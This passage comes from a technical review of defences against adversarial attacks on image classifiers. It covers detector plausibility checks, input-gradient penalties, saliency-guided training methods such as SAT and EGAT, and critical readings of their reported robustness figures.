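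Despite progress since then, at least one of the other claims remains implausible. It implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 20/255, which requires a classifier that scores 81% at 10/255. The best classifier on the leaderboard scores 75.28% at the smaller distance of 8/255.

The claim made for another detector, built for MNIST, was impossible. Under that claim, the attacker could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could simply replace a 3 with a real 8.

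Sim and Song's Grad-CAM detector reached an accuracy above 0.91 against AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3. If half the test images were clean, its false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most 18%. Assuming the classifier mislabels another 5%, the implied robust accuracy is at least 77%. The detector would then imply a classifier with that accuracy at half the budget, 0.15 or about 38/255, which is nearly five times the distance at which the best known classifier scores 75.28%. The detector's reported accuracy therefore probably would not hold against a good adaptive attack.

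A detector can pass this check and still not work, because the check only tests whether its claimed results are plausible. The check also doesn't cover patches, since its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which doesn't hold for them. If one patch changes the left side of an image and another changes the right side, no single patch could produce the combined change. The check therefore can't show whether the results of SentiNet and Jujutsu are plausible, so the evidence for those detectors has to come from adaptive attacks.

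### Cost per image

Most detectors have to examine every image, so small delays add up. At SentiNet's 2.5 seconds per image, one machine would take 29 days to check a million images. AmI needs one extra run of an altered network, while a full ML-LOO map of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 3,072 runs. Reporting the number of extra forward and backward passes alongside the seconds is useful because times depend on the hardware.

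Handling alarms also takes time. If a person spends ten seconds on each of the 33,000 false alarms in the first example, the review takes about 92 hours per million images. Jujutsu's repair stage reduces that work, and its average processing time per image stays low because it runs only on flagged images. But an attacker can raise that average by sending many images that trigger the repair stage, so the test should also measure the time per image when every image is flagged.

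## Penalising input gradients during training

Unlike a detector, a saliency regulariser adds computation only during training. The simplest one penalises the size of the input gradient at each training image.

### The first-order bound

Let $g=\nabla_xJ$ be the gradient of the loss $J$ at an image $x$. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g^\top\delta$, so the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes this product largest:

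$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}g^\top\delta=\epsilon\|g\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. The dual of $L_\infty$ is $L_1$, and $L_2$ is its own dual.

For an image of two pixels with gradient $(0.3,-0.4)$ and a budget of 0.1, the best change under $L_\infty$ is $(0.1,-0.1)$, which raises the loss by $0.03+0.04=0.07$. Under $L_2$, the best change points along the gradient. This change is $(0.06,-0.08)$, and it raises the loss by $0.018+0.032=0.05$.

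These figures ignore curvature. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, add a term for it:

$$J(x+\delta)\le J(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_*+\omega(\epsilon)$$

The term $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the budget, at any image. Suppose the classifier can't make a mistake until the loss has risen by 0.1. In the $L_\infty$ example the gradient accounts for 0.07, so the bound guarantees a correct label only if $\omega(\epsilon)$ is below 0.03. A robust model therefore needs a low initial loss, a small gradient and little curvature, and a gradient penalty directly targets only the gradient. For real networks $\omega(\epsilon)$ has to be estimated from samples, so the bound is only a rough guide and can't certify that a model is robust.

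Larger images make the problem worse. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that in many untrained networks the $L_1$ norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels would multiply the norm by seven. The same growth appeared in networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, although strong regularisation eventually removed it.

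### The penalised loss and its cost

For $L_\infty$ attacks, the bound suggests training on

$$J(x)+\lambda\|\nabla_xJ(x)\|_1$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions square the norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared form by letting the attacker make a change of any size but charging a cost that grows with its square. Squaring puts most of the pressure on images with large gradients and very little on the rest.

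Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the image forward and compute the loss.
2. Run backward to the pixels to get the gradient, and keep a record of that computation.
3. Add the weighted norm of the gradient to the loss.
4. Run backward from the total to the network's weights.

Step 4 has to differentiate through step 2, which is why the method is called double backpropagation. For example, if a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $J=\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the input gradient is $w(wx-y)$. Training can shrink this gradient by reducing $w$, which makes the output less sensitive to $x$, or by reducing the error $wx-y$, which may not make the output less sensitive.

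The second backward pass makes training slower. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, 2024) count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, five with the penalty and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On their hardware, each batch took 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds respectively.

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second pass. They take a short step $h$ along the normalised gradient $d$ and use the change in the loss:

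$$\|\nabla_xJ\|_2^2\approx\Big(\frac{J(x+hd)-J(x)}{h}\Big)^2$$

This added about 50% to the time of ordinary training on ImageNet. Another way to save time is to apply the penalty only every few steps, which made the extra computation negligible in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025). *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) computes perturbations from the network's parameters instead of input gradients, which takes less computation than three-step adversarial training. *DREG* (2026) instead penalises each layer's weights, scaled by the slopes of its activation functions.

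### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training with a small budget amounts to nearly the same thing. Suppose each training step averages the loss on a clean image and on its attacked copy. Substituting the first-order estimate for the attacked loss gives

$$\tfrac12J(x)+\tfrac12J(x+\delta)\approx J(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_xJ(x)\|_*$$

FGSM training is then an $L_1$ gradient penalty with weight $\epsilon/2$, or $\epsilon$ if the network trains only on attacked images. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks as the budget approaches zero.

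Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation by training small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, with one-step attacks and with seven-step PGD. At matching strengths, each penalty and its adversarial counterpart produced almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. PGD training offered no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the penalties. But the test attacks could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range (about 1.3/255), less than a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

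### Large budgets and curved losses

The gradient's contribution to the increase in loss grows in proportion to the budget, while curvature's contribution grows roughly with the square of the budget. Suppose curvature adds 0.02 to the 0.07 in the two-pixel example, where the budget is 0.1. If the budget rises to 0.4, the gradient contributes 0.28 and curvature about 0.32, so the penalty addresses less than half of the increase in loss.

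Linear reasoning can fail badly in one-step adversarial training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 4/255 scored 61.58% against AutoAttack at that budget. At 8/255, the same procedure scored 0.00%, though the network still labelled 84.89% of clean images correctly. Such a network resists the single-step attack used in training, but its loss is high elsewhere within the budget.

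Training with the gradient penalty didn't collapse like this when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet model for 100 epochs, whereas FGSM training did. However, the penalty acts only at the clean image. Their penalised and adversarially trained models had almost identical gradient norms and curvature at that point, but both quantities rose faster in the penalised model along the direction of an attack.

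In ReLU networks the gradient can also jump at a kink, which Finlay and Oberman point to as a source of gradient masking.

### Loss, logit or probability

"Input gradient" can mean the gradient of the loss, of a logit or of a probability, and these give different penalties. With two classes, let $G$ be the size of the gradient of the difference between the logits, and let $p$ be the probability of the true class. The loss gradient then has size $(1-p)G$, and the probability gradient has size $p(1-p)G$.

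| Probability of the true class | Logit difference | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $G$ | $0.01G$ | $0.0099G$ |
| 0.5 | $G$ | $0.5G$ | $0.25G$ |
| 0.01 | $G$ | $0.99G$ | $0.0099G$ |

A penalty on the loss gradient has the most effect on images the network misclassifies. It is nearly zero when the network is confident and correct, so the network can lower it by becoming more confident. For example, if the true class leads by 5 logits, multiplying every logit by 3 shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of more than 7,000 without changing any predicted label. A penalty on the probability gradient is nearly zero for all confident predictions, including wrong ones.

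Penalising the gradients of the logits, rather than of the loss, prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by becoming more confident. This is usually done with the Jacobian penalty, the sum of the squared derivatives of every class's logit with respect to every pixel. As with logit maps, the network can still reduce these derivatives by shrinking every logit or altering a term common to all of them. However, shrinking the logits raises the classification loss on images the network already classifies correctly, so training with both terms discourages it.

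### Ross and Doshi-Velez

Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it as a defence. They penalised the squared $L_2$ norm of the loss gradient in a small convolutional network, and compared this method with no defence, defensive distillation and FGSM training. They used three datasets: MNIST, house numbers, and notMNIST, which contains letters in varied fonts.

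The penalised networks resisted FGSM images made to fool other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against perturbations of size up to 0.3, the size used in its training, while the penalty generally did better against larger ones. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to images made using their own gradients, and those images also fooled all the other networks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from transferred attacks, which are weaker than direct ones.

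Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label images that had fooled each network. They counted how often people chose the attacker's label as the most plausible. They also counted how often the network's mistake seemed reasonable, meaning that people either found the attacker's label plausible or could not recognise the image.

| Dataset and measure | Gradient penalty | Undefended | Distilled |
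|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attacker's label chosen | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, mistake reasonable | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| House numbers, attacker's label chosen | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| House numbers, mistake reasonable | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

So the changes that fooled the penalised network were more often ones that people could see as meaningful. But the study was a small pilot that did not include adversarially trained networks, and the differences in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

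For the human study they used a variant that replaces the true label in the loss with equal weight on every class. On house numbers, penalising the gradient of the ordinary loss gave slightly better accuracy under FGSM than the variant, which sometimes made training unstable. They left penalties on logits for later work.

### Selective penalties

Later methods tried to penalise some gradients more than others. J-SIGR, from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, adds two terms to the loss:

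$$J+\lambda_m\sum_{d:\,M_d\le\beta}\Big(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2+\lambda_j\sum_{k,d}\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2$$

The first term penalises the loss gradient, but only at pixels whose saliency $M_d$ is below a threshold $\beta$. The second penalises the Jacobian of the outputs $z_k$, one for each class $k$, at all pixels. Both terms have a weight of 0.5. J-SIGR computes the saliency map by taking the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and passing it through a small layer trained to make the map resemble a real image. The paper describes $z_k$ as probabilities in one place and logits in another, so it is unclear what the second term penalises.

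On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy and 57.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for PGD training. There are several reasons to doubt these results. Another table in the preprint gives the same network 53.7% under PGD and lists 57.6% as its score under FGSM. That table's caption also suggests some of the training included adversarial examples. The attack had only seven steps, and stronger attacks can lower such scores substantially. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network's accuracy fell from 51.31% under 50-step PGD to 42.43% under AutoAttack.

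The transfer results are no more reliable. The preprint gives accuracies of 78.14% and 76.82% for CIFAR-10. The journal version, *Jacobian norm with selective input gradient regularization for interpretable adversarial defense* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), gives the same two figures for ImageNet. J-SIGR's results should be given little weight until someone reruns it against AutoAttack.

*Revisiting Gradient Regularization* (2023) acknowledges that Jacobian penalties are much less effective than adversarial training. It proposes saliency-aware gradient regularisation, which penalises the gradients of the wrong classes more than that of the true class. The idea is that a sharp response from the true class reflects the object itself, while the other gradients reflect distractions such as the background. The paper reports greater robustness and sharper saliency maps.

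The first-order bound does not justify penalising the true class's gradient less than the other classes' gradients. To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap between two logits, and the gradient of that gap is the true class's gradient minus the other class's. If the other class's gradient were zero, the attacker could still close the gap by lowering the true class's logit. Any benefit of the weighting must come from its effect on training.

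### Natural input gradients on ImageNet

The best evidence for gradient penalties comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who used a plain $L_1$ penalty on the loss gradient at clean images:

$$0.8\,J+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\|\nabla_xJ\|_1$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is 4/255. Dividing it by $\sigma=0.225$, the standard deviation used to normalise the images, converts it to the units the network receives. Because 1.2 is 1.5 times 0.8, the formula matches the first-order loss under an attack of 6/255, which is larger than the one in the test.

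They trained a Swin transformer for 100 epochs, starting from a pretrained model, and attacked it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised model reached 92% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy in 63% of the training time, without training on any attacked images. The two models are even closer at smaller budgets, though adversarial training aimed at those budgets might have widened the gap. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's component attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, so the result probably isn't due to the attacks stopping too early.

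On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% robust accuracy, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%.

Earlier penalties had done far worse on ImageNet, and the activation function seems to explain much of the difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and trained each version both ways. The robust accuracies are measured against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

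| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by more than 23 percentage points for models trained with the gradient penalty, but by less than 2 for adversarially trained models. A single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, illustrates why. Its slope with respect to $x$ is $w$ when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Changing the bias $b$ can switch the unit off and remove its gradient, yet the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is zero almost everywhere. Double backpropagation therefore gets no signal that changing $b$ would help, whereas it does get one with a smooth activation.

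Weaker penalties can still work with ReLU, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used successfully at their much smaller budget. It is less clear how sharply a smooth activation should bend. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that robustness peaked when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. However, they tested adversarial training rather than gradient penalties, with one run per setting. Ordinary SiLU worked well with the penalty, although its maximum second derivative is only 0.5.

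### Choosing the settings

A reasonable procedure, based on these results, is:

1. **Activation.** Use GeLU or SiLU. Replacing the ReLUs in a pretrained network destroys its accuracy at first, so fine-tune it before adding the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this for three epochs.
2. **Norm.** Penalise the dual of the attack's norm, so $L_1$ for $L_\infty$ attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties nearly interchangeable after rescaling. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ weight should be about 55 times the $L_1$ weight, because an image has 3,072 values and the factor is the square root of that number.
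3. **Starting weight.** Set $\lambda$ to the budget in the network's own input units. For 4/255 on ImageNet, that is about 0.07.
4. **Optimiser.** Use an adaptive one such as Adam and warm up with a learning rate of around $10^{-5}$. The gradient norm changes drastically at the start, and training can collapse without these precautions even in a smooth network.
5. **Final weight.** Try several larger and smaller values. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the one with the best accuracy under transferred FGSM attacks, provided that clean accuracy stayed at 97% of normal or better. A direct PGD attack on validation images is a better criterion, and the acceptable loss of clean accuracy has to be larger on ImageNet.

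Raising the penalty's weight has diminishing returns. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed the weights in their formula from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.6 and 1.4, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5.

If the penalty is too strong, clean accuracy drops and doesn't recover. In the extreme case, Ross and Doshi-Velez found equal accuracy on clean and attacked images, as one would expect from a network that has almost stopped responding to its input. Slow progress early in training isn't enough to show that the penalty is too strong, because well-regularised networks also took longer to reach normal accuracy.

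If the penalty is too weak, the gradient norm stays high and PGD still succeeds on most images. For scale, the average $L_1$ norm was 3,892 in an ordinary Swin transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so it needs measuring on held-out images, and stopping early can help.

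If a network has small gradients on held-out images and resists FGSM but fails against PGD, curvature is the likely cause, and a larger penalty weight may not fix it. One option is to penalise the gradient at attacked images, though this brings back the computation needed to generate them. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned their adversarially trained model this way for one epoch, its robust accuracy rose only from 56.12% to 56.49%.

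## Training terms that control where the map points or how much it moves

A gradient penalty shrinks every value in the map. Other training terms act on the map's pattern, and there are three main kinds.

A location term penalises saliency outside a region that someone has marked as relevant. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) gives a typical form:

$$J(x)+\lambda\,\|m\odot\nabla_xf(x)\|_2^2$$

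$J$ is the classification loss, $\lambda$ is the term's weight, and $f(x)$ is the model's output. The mask $m$ is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the term does not penalize steep gradients on the object.

A stability term penalises any difference between the map of an image and the map of a perturbed copy. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, minimise

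$$J(x)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient map, with absolute values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde x$ is the perturbed copy.

A masking term penalises changes in the output when the least salient pixels are overwritten. The version that Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, tested is

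$$J(x)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_m)\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

where $x_m$ is the overwritten copy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal.

Any of these terms might protect the prediction, the map or both. A term protects the prediction if it makes the label harder for an attacker to change, which is what robust accuracy measures. It protects the map if it makes the map harder to change while the label stays the same, which is the attack Ghorbani and colleagues introduced. Evidence that a term protects one is only weak evidence that it protects the other.

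### Stable maps and stable predictions

Levine and colleagues found on MNIST that adversarial training, which is meant to protect a network's labels, did almost nothing to protect its gradient maps. They attacked the maps of small networks without changing the labels, and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one with adversarial training, while two unrelated maps would overlap by about 25%.

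The stability term raised the overlap above 80% under the same attack. For each training batch, the method searched for the perturbed copy $\tilde x$ that kept its label but changed the map most, then updated the network on the loss above. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, even when $\lambda$ was very large. The experiment did not test attacks on this network's labels, so it supports a claim about maps only. As with a linear model, the map can be stable even when the prediction is easy to change.

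Some stability terms do protect the prediction, and the mathematics shows which. Take integrated gradients of the loss along the line from an image $x$ to an attacked copy $x'$. Their values add up exactly to the change in the loss:

$$J(x')-J(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')$$

Adversarial training keeps $J(x')$ low, so it already limits this sum. But as *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) points out, large changes can cancel. If one pixel contributes $+5$ and another $-5$, the loss hasn't changed, though the map has changed a lot. A stricter objective, which *FAR* (2020) presents as one case of a general framework, adds up the absolute values instead:

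$$J(x)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1$$

In the example this norm is 10. A sum can't exceed the sum of its terms' absolute values, so with $\lambda=1$ this objective is at least as large as the adversarial loss. Making the objective small therefore protects both the network's prediction and its map, at least within the budget and to the extent that training finds the true maximum.

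*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reaches a related result by comparing the maps for two classes at once. Suppose, for simplicity, that each map's values add up to its class score, and that the true class scores 5 and a rival scores 2. To change the label to the rival, an attack must close the gap of 3, so the absolute changes in the two maps must total at least 3. If training keeps the total below 3 for every permitted attack, none of them can change the label to that rival. Constraining only the true class's map doesn't guarantee this, because an attack can raise the rival's score without changing that map.

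This argument depends on the map's magnitude. It fails for maps rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and for standard Grad-CAM, where the ReLU discards evidence against the class.

Some experiments also suggest that training a network's saliency map can make its predictions more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to have interpretable gradients resisted attacks better. Using SmoothGrad improved robustness further, especially against large perturbations and attacks measured in a different norm.

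### A guarantee for SmoothGrad maps

Levine and colleagues also protected the map at test time, without retraining the network. Their Sparsified SmoothGrad takes the gradient map of each noisy copy of the input, sets the top values (for example, the top 10%) to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the results. Each value in the final map is the share of noisy copies in which that pixel was among the top values.

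Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest value in this map, $\sigma$ the noise level, and $\rho$ the largest Euclidean change the attacker may make. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels are certain to stay in the top $K$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(h_{[i]}\big)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\ \ge\ h_{[2K-i]}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.2$, a value of 0.80 shrinks to 0.71 on the left-hand side. The guarantee then holds if the value ranked $2K-i$ is no higher than 0.71.

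This formula assumes infinitely many noisy copies. With the usual 50, the allowance for sampling error made the guarantee useless on ImageNet, so the experiments there used 8,192. The guarantee does not protect the label, and it covers only very small changes to the image. The ImageNet results cover a Euclidean distance of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, while moving every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a distance of 1.52.

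### Stability from the learning rate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) got more stable maps by training with a larger learning rate, without adding any training term. The learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training changes the weights.

A large learning rate keeps training out of sharply curved regions of the loss. If the loss is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ for a weight $\theta$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$, so the steps grow without limit once the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. This is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas map stability depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the weight curvature limits the pixel curvature under fairly strong assumptions, including that training has nearly converged.

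They tested the idea on Imagenette with networks trained from scratch. The sensitivity score below measures how far an attack can turn the direction of the gradient map, and it ignores changes in magnitude. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Squared gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
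| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of roughly 35 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate did as well as the gradient penalty, which took about four times as long to train. The method in the last row produced perfectly stable maps but had 10% accuracy, which is what guessing would give with ten classes, so a method shouldn't be judged by its maps alone.

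Adversarial training helped the maps in this study but not in Levine and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different datasets, networks, attacks and measures of change, so the safest conclusion is that adversarial training sometimes protects the map as a side effect.

Mehrpanah and colleagues did not attack the labels, so their method has been shown to protect only the maps. The method also failed for maps built from a transformer's attention weights. These maps often became less stable at larger learning rates, which they trace to the softmax step that normalises the weights. Replacing that step restored the benefit, but the modified transformer can't reuse pretrained weights.

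### Boxes and outlines as perturbations

Even a location term that works perfectly can protect the prediction only partly, because the attacker can still perturb the object. Suppose the absolute gradient values add up to 6 on the object and 4 on the background. Removing the background gradient cuts the first-order effect of an $L_\infty$ attack from $10\epsilon$ to $6\epsilon$. If the network then comes to rely more on the object, the gradient there may rise and cancel this reduction.

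Like the plain gradient penalty, a location penalty acts only at the training image. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* describes location penalties on the gradient as fragile in highly non-linear models, because changing the irrelevant pixels can change the gradient.

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used location differently. Their Saliency-based Adversarial Training (SAT) has no map penalty. It turns a map into a cheap substitute for an attack and trains on the result:

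1. Give each pixel value a sign $s$. With a bounding box or an object outline, $s$ is $+1$ inside and $-1$ outside.
2. At epoch $t$, choose a random sign for each pixel value with probability $\alpha^t$, and $-s$ otherwise.
3. Change each pixel value by 8/255 in the chosen direction, and train on the altered image with the ordinary loss.

$\alpha$ is set so that 60% of the signs are random after 10 epochs and about 8% after 50. This schedule imitates adversarial training, in which the perturbations look random at first and later concentrate on the object.

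Step 2 is based on the most efficient way to turn class $y$ into class $j$, which is to move along $\nabla(z_j-z_y)$, where $z$ is a logit. Finding the best $j$ for every image is slow, so SAT drops the $z_j$ term and uses $-\nabla z_y$, the true class's gradient map with its sign reversed. This reasoning works for a signed gradient map but not for a box, which shows where the object is but not whether brightening or darkening a pixel would lower the true class's logit. By the end of training, SAT with boxes darkens the inside of every box and brightens the outside.

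The results fit this objection. The table gives accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, came with bounding boxes, and Flower-17 came with outlines of the flowers. The rows marked "noise" used random changes of up to 8/255.

| Training | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 3/255 | Flower-17, 1/255 | Flower-17, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.04% | 0.00% | 63.20% | 34.20% |
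| Noise | 9.45% | 0.77% | 64.56% | 36.20% |
| SAT | 9.79% | 0.77% | 66.17% | 38.93% |
| PGD | 18.91% | 11.37% | 72.38% | 70.30% |
| PGD and noise | 19.57% | 11.66% | 73.52% | 72.71% |
| PGD and SAT | 20.56% | 12.91% | 78.67% | 75.00% |

On Tiny ImageNet, noise alone gave nearly all of SAT's improvement. The outlines seem to add a little more on Flower-17. However, most of the figures there are multiples of 1/136, which suggests a test set of 136 images. If so, SAT gets two to four more images right than noise alone.

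Mixing SAT with PGD training looks more useful. It beat PGD with noise in every column and took 50% to 70% as long as PGD training, because some images used a ready-made perturbation. But the test attack was weak and never exceeded 4/255, half the budget used in training.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no bounding boxes, so Mangla and colleagues took maps from a second network, the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, an ordinary network scored 47.71%. SAT with guided-backpropagation maps from a ResNet-10 teacher scored 63.33% if the teacher had been adversarially trained and 10.87% if it had not. An adversarially trained teacher may well help, but the defender still has to do adversarial training to get one.

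SmoothGrad was the best of the four kinds of map compared on CIFAR-100. With an ordinary teacher, it scored 39.22% at 1/255, against 33.15% for noise. This is probably because SmoothGrad keeps the sign of the gradient, so SAT was training on something close to real adversarial examples made against the teacher. But at 4/255 it scored 4.49%, while PGD training scored 31.01%.

SAT can also teach the network to resist only the kind of perturbation used in training. One CIFAR-100 network, trained with boxes drawn from Grad-CAM++ maps, kept 63.87% accuracy under saliency-based perturbations of 8/255 but only 4.0% under PGD at 4/255.

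Marked regions may be more useful for limiting how much clean accuracy a model loses in adversarial training. On photographs of 200 bird species, PGD training cut a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 73.72% to 34.63%. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses the location of salient features, marked by people or software, to preserve useful but fragile features during adversarial training. It reports higher clean accuracy than comparable methods, with similar robust accuracy.

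### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined a location term, a stability term and adversarial training. Their method, EGAT, minimises

$$J(x)+\lambda_1\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\|f(x')\big)+\lambda_4\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2\Big]+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(\Phi(x),M(x)\big)+\lambda_3R$$

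Here $x'$ is a PGD example made from $x$, and $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map. The bracketed part penalises changes in the output and the map under attack. $\mathrm{BCE}$, the binary cross-entropy, is smallest when the map matches a guide map $M$. The last term, $R$, uses blends of two images with the same label and favours compact maps. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.2, so map stability counts a tenth as much as agreement with the guide.

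The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image, so it needs no annotation, but brightness is a poor measure of relevance. If the image shows a black dog in front of a white wall, the guide map has high values on the wall and low values on the dog.

The paper's theoretical argument bounds how much the output can change when only the background changes, by an amount $\Delta$:

$$\|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\|\le\|\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}}f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

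The first term contains the gradient on the background, which a location term can reduce. The second contains $\kappa$, a limit on how fast the map changes, which a stability term can reduce. A plain gradient penalty targets only the first term, which is a good reason to combine location and stability terms. However, the proof treats the map as an input gradient, while EGAT uses Grad-CAM.

Chen, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on eight photo datasets, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. They attacked it with ten-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. They also trained it with parts of the loss removed. The table gives accuracy under attack for seven of the datasets.

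| Images | Ordinary | Guide, no adversarial term | Adversarial term, no guide | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 11.32% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 7.42% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 17.22% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 36.22% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.89% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 4.35% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
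| Location 100 | 12.13% | 26.64% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

Almost all the protection comes from the adversarial term. Adding the guide to it lowered accuracy under attack by 2 percentage points on average. On the eighth set, Caltech101, the guide raised accuracy from 97.34% to 98.23%.

Without the adversarial term, the guide had uneven effects. It helped substantially at Location 38, although the blended images in $R$ may account for some of the gain. On SUN09 and at Location 46, it improved the maps on both of the paper's quality measures but barely changed accuracy under attack, so the maps alone would have been a misleading sign of robustness. One measure is how far the class's probability falls when the highlighted area is removed, where a larger fall is better. At Location 46, this fall grew from 43.43 to 49.52 points, while accuracy under attack rose only from 3.61% to 4.35%.

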